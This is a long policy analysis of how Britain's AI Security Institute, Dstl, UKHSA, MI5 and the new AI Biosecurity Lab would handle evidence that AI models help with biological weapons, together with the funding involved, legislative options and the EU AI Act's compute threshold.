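*AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, has since started an AI Threat Assessment Centre. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned at about the same time that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). It is unclear what part, if any, AISI has in the new centre.

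AISI very probably receives secret briefings as well, since there would be little reason to put a virologist through Developed Vetting for a job that never involved top secret material. The New York Times reports that some of AISI's staff came from the intelligence agencies and that the institute works with those agencies on emerging threats. AISI's interim director in March 2026 was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. But clearance only makes a person eligible to see secret information. The organisation that holds the information decides whom to tell, and nothing public shows what Dstl tells AISI.

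### What Dstl can offer

Dstl's scientists study how biological weapons work to defend against them, and Britain did its own weapons research at Porton Down before abandoning it. They are therefore better placed than most academic virologists to identify the stages of a weapons project where people fail.

Dstl also leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, which tries to establish whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. It began with ten laboratories and more than £1 million. Together, the laboratories cover food and diseases of people, animals, plants and farmed fish. They are developing shared methods to spot signs that someone has altered an organism's genes, and a system for alerting each other when they find any.

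The UK government reported that by July 2026 all the laboratories in the network had the consortium's first shared analysis tool and had completed a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering, working with Canada's public health agency. Another £1.5 million had gone into research that improved their ability to tell whether an organism had grown in a laboratory. The rules for handling evidence were still in draft, and the consortium does not expect to declare even an initial operating capability until 2027.

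This work is relevant to AISI because people who look for traces of genetic engineering know a good deal about how it goes wrong. They could also advise on whether an organism made with a model's help would be harder to trace. In return, AISI could help the consortium evaluate its new AI-based tools, which the consortium plans to do over the coming year, perhaps without much experience of testing AI. This exchange would make sense, but there is no public sign of it.

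### What UKHSA can offer

UKHSA's main expertise is in what happens after people fall ill. It led the British response to the Andes hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in April 2026, which included sending a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and tracing people who might have caught the virus. Staff who do this work can estimate how quickly doctors would notice an unusual infection and how far it would have spread by then. AISI needs such estimates to judge how much harm a single successful attacker could do.

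UKHSA also runs a diagnostic platform for metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one suspected pathogen. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform processed about 900 samples and found a likely cause of disease in more than 90% of them. It could catch an engineered pathogen that no ordinary test was designed to find. UKHSA has also rated 24 families of pathogens by their potential to cause epidemics and pandemics, to guide spending on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. AISI could use the ratings to decide which areas of virology its tests of AI models should cover.

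UKHSA also builds AI tools for biology, including some that analyse drug resistance in tuberculosis and others that estimate whether a strain of bird flu could spread to people, so that health officials can monitor the riskiest strains before anyone catches them. UKHSA and the University of Glasgow trained five machine-learning models on about 50,000 genetic features of bird flu viruses. *An AI for an AI*, a 2025 preprint about the work, describes how separate models analyse the segments of the virus's genome and a larger system combines their results. The scientists who did this have experience building a specialised biological model and finding out when it is wrong, which would be useful to AISI now that it studies such models.

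UKHSA's experience with language models is less relevant. By March 2025 its staff had evaluated them on 16 tasks that involved sorting public health text or extracting information from it. Another of its AI systems matches misspelt or incomplete records to countries of birth, which cut the number of records staff must fully review by hand for tuberculosis screening from about 40,000 a year to 6,000. This system would not help anyone decide whether a model's advice on growing a virus is dangerous.

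### Secrecy, staffing and pay

Suppose a Dstl scientist knows from a secret source why a past weapons programme failed at a certain stage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could use this to write a much better test, but the test might then become secret, and AISI could no longer show it to outside reviewers who lack clearance. AISI might also have to tell a developer that its model gives dangerous help without explaining why that help matters. It already says that its methods and objectives are too sensitive to publish in full.

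AISI also tests some models before their release, and a company that trusts it with an unfinished product may not want scientists elsewhere in government to see it. This problem is easier to solve, at least in part. A virologist can judge whether an answer is correct without knowing which model wrote it, so AISI could remove the names before sending answers out for review. Concealing the model's identity would be harder if the reviewer needed to question the model directly.

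Scientists who understand both pathogens and AI are also scarce. AISI, Dstl, UKHSA and the new AI Biosecurity Lab all want them, and each appointment may leave a vacancy elsewhere in government. UKHSA told its board in March 2025 that restructuring and daily work had slowed its own adoption of AI, so it may have little time to help AISI, and would have even less during an outbreak.

Pay may make the competition worse. Most of AISI's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, about two-fifths to half of which is a "technical allowance" on top of the base salary. At the lowest level it advertises, the base salary is £39,850 and the allowance adds at least £25,150. If Dstl and UKHSA pay similar scientists close to the base salary, AISI can easily recruit from them, but a secondee who stayed on the old salary could earn far less than a colleague doing the same work.

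Even with enough people, AISI would need to consult the right ones. A public health scientist may know exactly how a virus spreads through a hospital but have no idea what a hostile group would find difficult, while a weapons specialist may know the reverse. Ministers have spoken publicly only about AISI's link with Dstl. If that link is much stronger in practice than the one with UKHSA, AISI's advice may be better on whether an attack is feasible than on how many people it would harm.

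### Hiring specialists or borrowing them

The main argument for hiring specialists is speed. A developer may give AISI only a few weeks with a model before release. Specialists on staff already have clearance and access to the models, and a virologist among them can check a strange answer the same day. They also learn how models behave, including how easily people believe a fluent wrong answer, and they can help design a test from the start instead of correcting it at the end.

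A small team cannot cover all of biology, though. An expert on respiratory viruses may only be able to make educated guesses about bacterial toxins. Practical knowledge also goes out of date, and AISI expects its recruits to work at least nine days a fortnight, which leaves almost no time to keep up a laboratory job. People who design a test may also be slow to see its flaws. An outsider might have questioned sooner how much detail AISI's petunia exercise required.

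Borrowed experts bring wider and more current knowledge, as well as access to laboratories that AISI would need years to build. (Dstl itself will not begin the concept design of its new building at Porton Down until the 2027–28 financial year.) When AISI was still new, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised it to rely on regular reviews of the scientific literature and consultation with experts, because the think tank thought tests were not yet a practical way to assess specialised biological models. AISI has since begun to test such models, but it still needs experts to interpret the results.

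AISI cannot always count on borrowing specialists, because Dstl and UKHSA can refuse to lend them. Dstl serves the armed forces first, and UKHSA must put a real outbreak ahead of a hypothetical one. AISI therefore seems right to build a permanent team, provided that it also has a firm claim on outside specialists for questions its own staff cannot answer. It would be enough for Dstl and UKHSA to promise a set number of days a year from named experts, with a deadline for urgent questions. The government could publish the number of days and the deadline without revealing anything about a pathogen, a model or a person.

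## How test results become decisions in British government

Once AISI and its advisers agree that a result is serious, someone in government has to decide what to do. No British law assigns that decision. Biological security has an elaborate structure of lead departments and committees, and AISI has good access to the Prime Minister, but the government has published very little about how AISI connects to that structure.

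### The hypothetical case, step by step

In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a frontier model in a month, and AISI has found that the model greatly helps untrained people with laboratory work on viruses.

Testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a documented step. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that they keep from the public. The timing is less realistic. The American laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, so AISI would have needed the model well before the final month, or would have tested an earlier version. If it tested an earlier version, the developer could object that the finished product is different.

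Public sources also document AISI's reports to developers, which help them fix weaknesses, but each developer decides what to do next. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), officials have worked with companies to address chemical and biological misuse and to "develop their own thresholds". A threshold is the level of ability at which a company promises to take extra precautions. The company therefore decides what counts as too dangerous and whether AISI's result reaches that level.

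A briefing for ministers is likely. AISI's directors wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A warning from AISI can therefore reach the top of government very quickly. But that letter was a general warning that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and the government published it. A warning about one company's unreleased model would be confidential and might go to officials first.

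It is also unclear how bad a result must be before AISI tells a minister. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Without a threshold, AISI's directors have to use their own judgement, and a minister who hears nothing cannot be sure whether the model was harmless or its results were worrying but not quite bad enough to report.

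AISI would probably tell the security agencies too. Kyle wrote in 2025 that the institute works with "the national security community", and some of its experts now contribute to a new assessment centre at MI5.

It is not known whether anyone would warn UKHSA. In its July 2026 progress report on biological security, the UK government does not describe any route from AISI to the agency. A warning might go through the Department of Health and Social Care or the Cabinet Office. It would need to be fairly specific to be useful. If UKHSA heard only that a new model helps beginners with viruses, it would not know which diagnostic tests to prepare or which infections to look for.

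The last step is the decision, and it is unknown who would make it. Ministers can apply pressure. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to OpenAI's within days. Narayan told developers in October that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). The developer in the hypothetical case might well agree with that advice and still believe its safeguards were adequate.

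### Who is responsible for what

The Biological Security Strategy divides its work into 15 outcomes, each with a lead department or agency. The Cabinet Office leads on governance and coordination, and since 2023 the government has appointed a lead minister for biosecurity and set up a dedicated unit to keep departments working together. These are the outcomes that matter most for AI-enabled risk:

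| Task | Lead | Where AI appears in the July 2026 progress report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | DSIT, since broken up | As a risk: AISI's published findings and options for a new law |
| Preventing biological weapons | Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre | As a risk: a paper for an international export-control group |
| Limiting the spread of disease | Health and environment departments, Foreign Office | As a tool: finding treatments for new pathogens |
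| Biosurveillance | UKHSA | As a tool: analysing disease data |
| Microbial forensics | Ministry of Defence | As a tool: detecting engineered organisms |
| International response | Foreign Office | Not mentioned |
| Response plans | Cabinet Office | Not mentioned |
| Vaccines and treatments within 100 days | Health department and UKHSA | Not mentioned |

The organisations that try to prevent biological threats treat AI mainly as a danger, while those that detect them treat it as a useful tool. Both views are reasonable, but as a result nobody is responsible for passing a worrying test result from the first group to the second. The government's only stated plan for AISI under the strategy is to publish another Frontier AI Trends Report, which it says will help officials develop policy. An annual report is poorly suited to warning of risks from a model due for release the next month.

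Responsible innovation is the policy area that most closely fits AISI's findings, but the progress report predates DSIT's break-up and doesn't name a new department to lead on it. The obvious candidates are the Cabinet Office, which has taken over AISI, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the latter takes the lead, AISI will be in a different department from the policy its results are supposed to inform.

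The strategy's warning system, the Biothreats Radar, does not cover AI models either. As the government describes it, the radar tracks pathogens, so it would not detect a model that might help someone make one. The Cabinet Office leads on the radar, which combines government data with public information about human, animal and plant diseases. Fourteen departments and agencies use it, and it helped officials follow the 2026 hantavirus outbreak.

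Britain has also practised for outbreaks much more than for warnings of this kind. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, involved thousands of people and an invented virus from a fictional island. The UK Microbial Forensics Consortium plans a tabletop exercise on a deliberate release. Both exercises start after a pathogen has been released or begun to spread. An exercise that started with a test result would be cheap to run, and officials would learn in an afternoon who expects to be notified and by whom.

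### The quarterly meetings

Directors general, the civil servants one rank below the head of a department, meet every quarter to push departments to deliver the strategy. Departments report on their progress twice a year, and officials use a central database of these reports to make sure the directors general discuss how to reduce risks that affect several departments. Over the coming year, the government wants to use the meetings to check that departments' priorities take account of rapid advances in technology, which would include a dangerous ability in a new AI model.

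A subgroup of chief scientific advisers on chemical, biological and radiological security also meets every quarter to provide "expert advice and challenge on policy development". This would be a sensible place for defence and health scientists to debate what a test result means. The government does not list the members of either group, so AISI may already attend both.

There are two other quarterly meetings. One is with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which matters because most of UKHSA's work covers only England. In the other, the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, chaired by Lord Vallance, brings together experts from industry, universities and think tanks to advise on engineering biology and its overlap with AI. The panel could usefully advise on general policy, but a developer would probably not want its members to discuss an unreleased model.

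Quarterly meetings suit budgets and long projects. In the hypothetical case, there is only about a one-in-three chance that one would fall in the month before release. Officials would not wait for the next meeting. The government reports "frequent" ministerial briefings on biological threats, and the Cabinet Office could call people together at short notice. But with the release date approaching, it would have to decide whom to call and whether people from health and defence could see a company's confidential information, unless it had settled both questions in advance.

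### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre in a speech on 13 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that the centre sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. That list, which may be incomplete, does not include Dstl or UKHSA. AISI's virologists and bacteriologists could supply some biological knowledge, but it is not clear whether they are among the experts AISI contributes.

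McCallum said the centre's job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and that it would give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not present competing views. It is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats.

This could fill a gap, because AISI's tests cannot show whether anyone wants to misuse a model. McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The misuse that worries him most, AI changing the threat from biological weapons, has not happened yet. If the centre knew of a group trying to recruit microbiologists, AISI's result would look much more urgent.

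It could also point out when a test has examined the wrong people. Filippa Lentzos, of King's College London, told the Guardian that the more immediate concern is well-resourced groups and states, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". AISI's result in the hypothetical case is about beginners, so it would give little indication of how much the same model helps a trained team.

Experts disagree about whether laboratory skill is still the main obstacle to a biological attack, and a single agreed assessment can easily hide that disagreement. A minister ought to know about it before deciding whether to put pressure on a company. The centre could therefore report how confident it is and why any of its experts dissent.

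Intelligence can also go out of date while a model is still in use. The centre might correctly report that no known group is interested in biological weapons, but that could change within a year. If it does, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ministers should therefore rely less on a reassuring threat assessment when the developer plans to release the weights.

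### When a developer sees something suspicious

AISI tests models before anyone has misused them. Afterwards, the developer is usually the first to see a problem because it can examine what its customers ask. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five instances of people using its model Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The report covered December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic did not claim that the users meant harm or that an attack was imminent.

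The figure of five is hard to interpret because Anthropic counted only what it noticed and considered serious enough to flag, and because the same work can be part of a weapons project or vaccine research. Better detection would raise the number even if nobody's behaviour changed. Other companies may look less carefully, and nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

It is not clear where Anthropic sent the details, or whether any of the five users were in Britain. A published report is too slow to serve as a warning, since some of the activity may have been nine months old when this one appeared. A responsible company would presumably contact the authorities directly if it thought someone was dangerous, but British law does not require AI developers to report incidents of this kind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this as one of its ten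 gaps.

A developer that wanted to report a British user could reasonably go to several bodies. AISI would understand the model and already has contacts at the company, but it does not investigate people. The police and MI5 do, but they would need a biologist to explain whether the user's questions made sense. UKHSA might recognise the user as someone doing legitimate research on a dangerous pathogen, which could avoid an unnecessary investigation. The new MI5 centre seems well placed to receive such reports and consult the others, provided it has someone from health to ask.

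A legal duty to report would need careful limits. If companies had to report every conversation about a dangerous pathogen, they would overwhelm investigators with questions from students and doctors, and expose the private work of many innocent people. A duty limited to cases that a company's own specialists still find worrying after review would produce far fewer reports, perhaps a handful a year from each developer if Anthropic's five are typical.

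### What AISI can do by agreement, and what the government has promised to change

Everything AISI does with a company, from testing an unreleased model to suggesting better safeguards, depends on the company's agreement. The committee of MPs points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee also found that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a release.

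Existing law applies to some of the people involved. The Biological Weapons Act 1974, for example, makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon. The police could use it against a user trying to make one, but a company that releases a capable model would not normally be committing that offence, because its purpose is different.

The government came closest to promising a new law on this subject in its July 2026 progress report. It said that over the following twelve months it aimed to "scope options to legislate" to carry out recommendations in the Biological Security Strategy, including on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". Scoping options means working out what a law might contain, which comes well before drafting one, and the words "as soon as parliamentary time allows" set no deadline for passing it. The government did not explain which capabilities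 it meant, which could include general models such as Claude, specialised biological models, automated laboratories, or all three.

Keir Starmer's ministers made the commitment on 14 July, and Burnham became Prime Minister later that month. Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" comes from the new government, but is far less specific about biology than the earlier commitment.

Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported in October that ministers were also planning changes to legislation and a new approach to incidents. Carrillo describes preparations for large-scale incidents caused by increasingly autonomous AI systems, a different danger from a person using a model to make a pathogen. The government is preparing a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill for responding to any pandemic pathogen, which could be valuable after an AI-assisted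 attack but is not designed to prevent one.

The MPs published their report on 18 November, with recommendations for closing each of the ten gaps. They want the government to combine targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. Select committees cannot make law, but the government normally replies to their reports within two months, so in early 2027 it should have to state its position on powers of access and a power to stop releases.

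Prime Minister Burnham is also seeking an agreement among members of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, on principles that include independent verification of how companies develop AI. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

### Should AISI's access remain voluntary?

The voluntary system has worked better than one might expect. Companies can give AISI a model as soon as it is ready, without lawyers arguing over what a statute entitles AISI to see, so AISI sees it early enough for the developer to change it. They can also speak frankly about weaknesses, because AISI has no power to fine them. A company facing a regulator would have a reason to hand over only what the law required, and might leave out the unfinished safeguards on which AISI's advice would be most useful. Companies' cooperation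 matters a lot to such a small organisation.

AISI depends on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the "goodwill" of the companies, and they describe its access as under threat. In autumn 2026, American developers withheld new models for 17 days at the White House's request, which showed that access can be interrupted. A company is most likely to withdraw its goodwill when it is behind its rivals and suspects that the result will be bad, which is when testing matters most. Depending on goodwill may also make AISI cautious about criticising a company whose next model it hopes to test. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

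Legal powers would make access more dependable and would give the final decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Narayan began the October speech on AI by recalling that Britain's first laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. Narayan rightly argued from this that expertise matters as much as legislation. But the inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI has no equivalent power.

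The strongest practical objection is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. A British law could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain, but Britain would struggle to make a company in California hand over an unreleased model, especially if the American government objected. The company might launch in Britain later instead. The delay would do little to protect British users, since someone abroad could use the model to make a pathogen that then spread to Britain. A law would offer even less protection against an open-weight model published elsewhere.

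A British law could still be useful, though these are good reasons not to expect too much from it. Large developers want to sell to British companies and the government, and several have offices in London. A condition on selling in Britain would give ministers bargaining power, and it would be easier to defend to Washington if it applied equally to every developer.

The hypothetical case also shows that the two main powers under discussion solve different problems. The developer has already given AISI its model, so a power to demand access would change nothing, but ministers have no way to delay the release if the company disagrees with AISI's finding. If the developer were secretive, ministers would need the power to demand access, because a power to stop a release would be hard to use fairly if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

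A narrow law could provide both without turning AISI into a regulator. It could require developers to offer the most capable models for testing a fixed time before they launch in Britain, and let a minister order a short delay when AISI finds a serious biological risk. The minister would have to consult health and defence scientists first, and the company could appeal. AISI would still depend on goodwill for anything the law did not require, and some companies might become less open with it. The law still seems worthwhile, because at present a company can reject AISI's warning and release the model anyway, and the officials who would have to deal with an outbreak may not know about the warning.

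## The AI Biosecurity Lab and the National AI Biosecurity Initiative

Ministers have moved faster on funding than on legislation. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to find outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. AISI remains responsible for testing whether AI models are dangerous.

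### The government's money

HM Treasury split the £165 million into £100 million for the lab and £65 million for biosurveillance (the search for early signs of disease) and medical countermeasures. The £120 million announced for AISI the same day is separate. Koopman (2026) reported the same figures in *Budget 2026* on Budget day, along with a new £40 million unit to deal with AI systems that escape their intended controls. The unit has no stated role in biology.

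Four companies are also contributing to the lab:

| From | To | Contribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | AI Biosecurity Lab | Money | £100 million |
| OpenAI | AI Biosecurity Lab | Computing power, model credits and model access | £100 million |
| Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Model credits, model access and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | AI Biosecurity Lab | Joint research and possibly model access | Not stated |
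| Basecamp Research | AI Biosecurity Lab | Biological models and expertise | Not stated |
| Government | Biosurveillance and medical countermeasures | Money | £65 million |
| Government | AISI | Money | £120 million |

The Cabinet Office describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million, but only the government's £100 million is cash. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the government has not said how long that money must last. It would provide £20 million a year over five years, or £10 million a year over ten. Fifty scientists on £145,000 each, near the top of what AISI usually offers, would cost £7.25 million a year in salaries alone. The lab could therefore afford a good research team for five years, but probably not both a team and its own high-security laboratory.

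It is also unclear who will receive the other £65 million. UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) are the obvious candidates because they are the public bodies in the initiative. The Treasury says the lab's £100 million is for detection and surveillance, but the Cabinet Office says the lab will also work on vaccines and treatments. If the Cabinet Office is right, the two sums cover much the same subjects, and someone will have to prevent duplication.

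The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, written before the lab existed, called for urgent spending on systems to look for new pathogens in wastewater from British airports. The £65 million could pay for these systems, though the Treasury has not said it will.

The lab is a large investment by the standards of earlier British work on AI and biological defence. A few months before, the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* competition had offered up to £2 million in total for an expected five to seven projects on detection, AI-assisted vaccines and treatments, and protective equipment. But the lab is much smaller than the billion-pound investment described in the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, and its tools will be most useful if those centres have the staff and equipment to act on what the tools find.

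### What the companies are giving

A model credit lets the lab use a company's AI model without paying. The company sets the price, so £100 million in credits may cost it far less than that to provide. The lab also cannot use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. The government hopes to attract philanthropic funding, which could pay for staff and equipment, but it has not named any donors.

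The lab may struggle to use everything on offer. If the full £200 million came as credits, a lab with 100 staff would have to use £400,000 worth of AI per person every year for five years. Large teams of AI agents could use that much, but scientists would still need to check the results, and the lab has to pay those scientists from the government's £100 million. The lab is therefore likely to run short of money for staff before it uses up its credits.

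Access to the models may be more valuable than the credits. OpenAI will offer "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and Anthropic has also promised trusted access. The term usually means that a company lets vetted users do things its safeguards would block for the public. The lab probably needs such access for vaccine research on dangerous viruses.

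Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity experts will collaborate with the lab, but the company has made a weaker promise about its models, saying only that it "will look to" provide access to Gemini and its specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will supply its models and technical help, so the lab will have specialised biological models as well as general ones from the start.

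Such contributions are becoming common. Stan reports that the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million to British AI safety research earlier in October, also as computing power instead of cash.

### What the lab will do

The government calls the lab the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity. Whether that is true depends on the definition, since SecureBio, the American non-profit, already tests AI agents on biological tasks. Its tests measure what AI can do, whereas the lab is supposed to build tools that health agencies can use.

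Its first task is early detection. Britain already has the Biothreats Radar and a metagenomics programme in the National Health Service, which the UK government lists among the successes of its biological strategy. Metagenomics produces a huge number of genetic fragments per sample. Software can match most of them to known organisms, but an unfamiliar pathogen may have no close match. AI could estimate what an unmatched fragment does, or detect similar fragments in samples from several hospitals.

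More detection also means more false alarms. Suppose a new tool wrongly flags 1% of ordinary samples. UKHSA's metagenomics platform handled about 900 samples in six months, so its scientists would have to investigate about nine false alarms. At 100,000 samples there would be about 1,000, and the few real threats could easily get lost among them. The lab will need to learn from UKHSA how many alarms it can follow up, and the two should probably agree a limit before the lab builds anything.

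The other early task is to speed up vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. A minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that AI's most credible contribution to vaccines is at the design stage, for example in predicting how a pathogen will evade immunity. But design is not usually the slowest stage. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took up most of the year before Britain approved it in January 2021.

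The lab could still save time later in the process. A better design might avoid a failed trial, and a vaccine that protects against a whole family of viruses could be ready before an outbreak starts. The lab will work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which approves medicines in Britain, to prepare for health emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. If the MHRA decides in advance what evidence it wants about an AI-designed vaccine, developers will not have to find out during a pandemic. Manufacturing depends on others, including Moderna. In July 2026, the UK government listed Moderna's new vaccine centre at Harwell among the past year's achievements.

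The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The government wants it to recruit technical specialists and have enough autonomy to work quickly, as AISI does. An advisory committee will include scientific experts from universities, industry and non-profit groups such as charities. Stan notes that the announcement did not name a director, site or start date. The government has also not said who will appoint the board, whether the committee can overrule anyone, or whether employees of the supplying companies can sit on it.

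### Where the lab and AISI overlap

If a model helped beginners work on viruses, AISI would measure how much it helped and suggest better safeguards. The lab could improve the chance of detecting an infection if someone misused the model anyway. Doing both would be reasonable, particularly for open-weight models.

Using AI for defence and measuring its dangers can involve the same work. A model that predicts how a virus might evade immunity is useful to a vaccine designer, but it could also help someone make an existing vaccine fail. If the lab builds such models, someone should test them before it shares them. AISI is the natural choice, since it has begun to study specialised biological models, but the government has not given it this role.

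The two organisations will also compete for the few virologists who understand language models. A scientist who wants to publish may prefer the lab, because much of AISI's work is secret. The lab might also be able to pay more than a government body can, because it is independent. Joint appointments could ease the competition, provided both employers agree which commercial and security secrets the scientist may share between them.

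Data will be harder to share than staff. To build a detection tool, the lab will probably want genetic sequences and patient records from UKHSA and the health service, and animal disease data from APHA. AISI has little use for patient records, but records of failed experiments would help it judge whether a model's advice solves a real problem. The lab would have such records if its researchers tested AI-generated ideas in practice. One set of access rules is unlikely to suit both the health data and the experimental data, because the main reason to restrict the former is patients' privacy, while some of the latter might help an attacker.

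The AI Biosecurity Lab and AISI also both need laboratory facilities. The Lab has to check that a proposed treatment works outside a computer, and AISI has to check whether people can carry out a model's instructions. Dstl and UKHSA have suitable facilities but need them for their own work. If the Lab does not build its own, it could be competing with AISI for bench time at the same agencies.

The Cabinet Office names UKHSA, APHA and Dstl as the lab's partners, but does not explain how the lab and AISI will share staff, data or laboratories. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued that the real test of British policy would be whether ministers backed their ambitions with investment and "an integrated operational doctrine", or an agreed way of working together. The October announcement provides the investment, but there is little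 sign yet of such a doctrine.

The most serious omission is a way for the lab's scientists to warn AISI. They will use powerful models on real biological problems every day, perhaps with fewer safeguards than the public version has, and may well notice a dangerous ability that AISI's tests missed. They ought to be able to report it to AISI immediately, without permission from the company that gave them access. The contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic should say so.

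Warnings from AISI to the lab are more difficult. If AISI found that an unreleased model gave dangerous help with a certain family of viruses, the lab could start improving detection of that family. But AISI would have to share a developer's confidential information with an organisation that the developer's competitors also support. AISI could reduce this problem by telling the lab only which viruses to prioritise.

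### Suppliers whose models the government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both let AISI test their models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Both companies now also support a lab that works with Dstl, which helps AISI assess what AI models can do. Dstl scientists could therefore assess a model made by a company whose free credits support their colleagues' research.

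The companies are not paying AISI through the lab, and the extra £120 million from the Treasury makes AISI less likely to need their help. Their contributions could affect ministers more. If AISI reported a serious problem with an Anthropic model, ministers might have to put public pressure on a company that was contributing up to £100 million to one of the government's flagship projects. They could have that in mind even if the company made no threats.

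There are good arguments for accepting the offers. A lab meant to apply the best AI to biology has to get it from the few companies that make it, and paying full price would leave less money for scientists. Companies whose products may raise the risk of an attack should arguably contribute to defence against one. Having several suppliers also makes the lab less dependent on any one of them.

A search of news and policy publications found no public comment on this conflict of interest at the lab from any named researcher or institution, and no government response, but the search did not cover everything published after the Budget. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had raised a similar concern seven weeks before the lab was announced. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford planned to remain chair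 of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider such a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the relevant decision. Clifford could leave a meeting when ARIA discussed Anthropic, but the lab cannot stay out of decisions about models it uses every day, so it would need other protections. The government could publish its agreements with the companies, including a promise that their support does not depend on AISI's findings or on how the lab's scientists rate their models. Dstl could also keep staff who assess a company's models off projects that use that company's credits. Both measures would be cheap, and the lab could still accept the companies' help.

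Relying on American companies brings a different risk. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that technology executives warned before the Budget that Britain could become too dependent on foreign suppliers, though they were discussing AI in general. Narayan said in the Treasury's announcement that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the lab's two largest company contributions come from the United States. The White House could presumably interrupt the lab's access to new American models, as it interrupted AISI's. The lab should therefore ensure that any detection system it gives UKHSA can also run on a model Britain controls, even if that model is somewhat less capable.

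## What EU law requires on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

In Britain, developers voluntarily submit their models to government tests for biological risk and act on the results. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. But the Act barely mentions biological weapons. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which lets each developer decide how much risk is too much.

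### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The strictest rules apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* of the Act gives two ways for a model to enter this class. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and training computation.

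Because abilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating point operations. A floating point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

Engineers usually estimate a model's training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A company that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion operations, or 9.6 × 10^24, which is just under the threshold of 10^25. If it then trains the model on another 500 billion tokens of scientific papers, it adds 0.6 × 10^24. The Act counts cumulative computation, so the total is now 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

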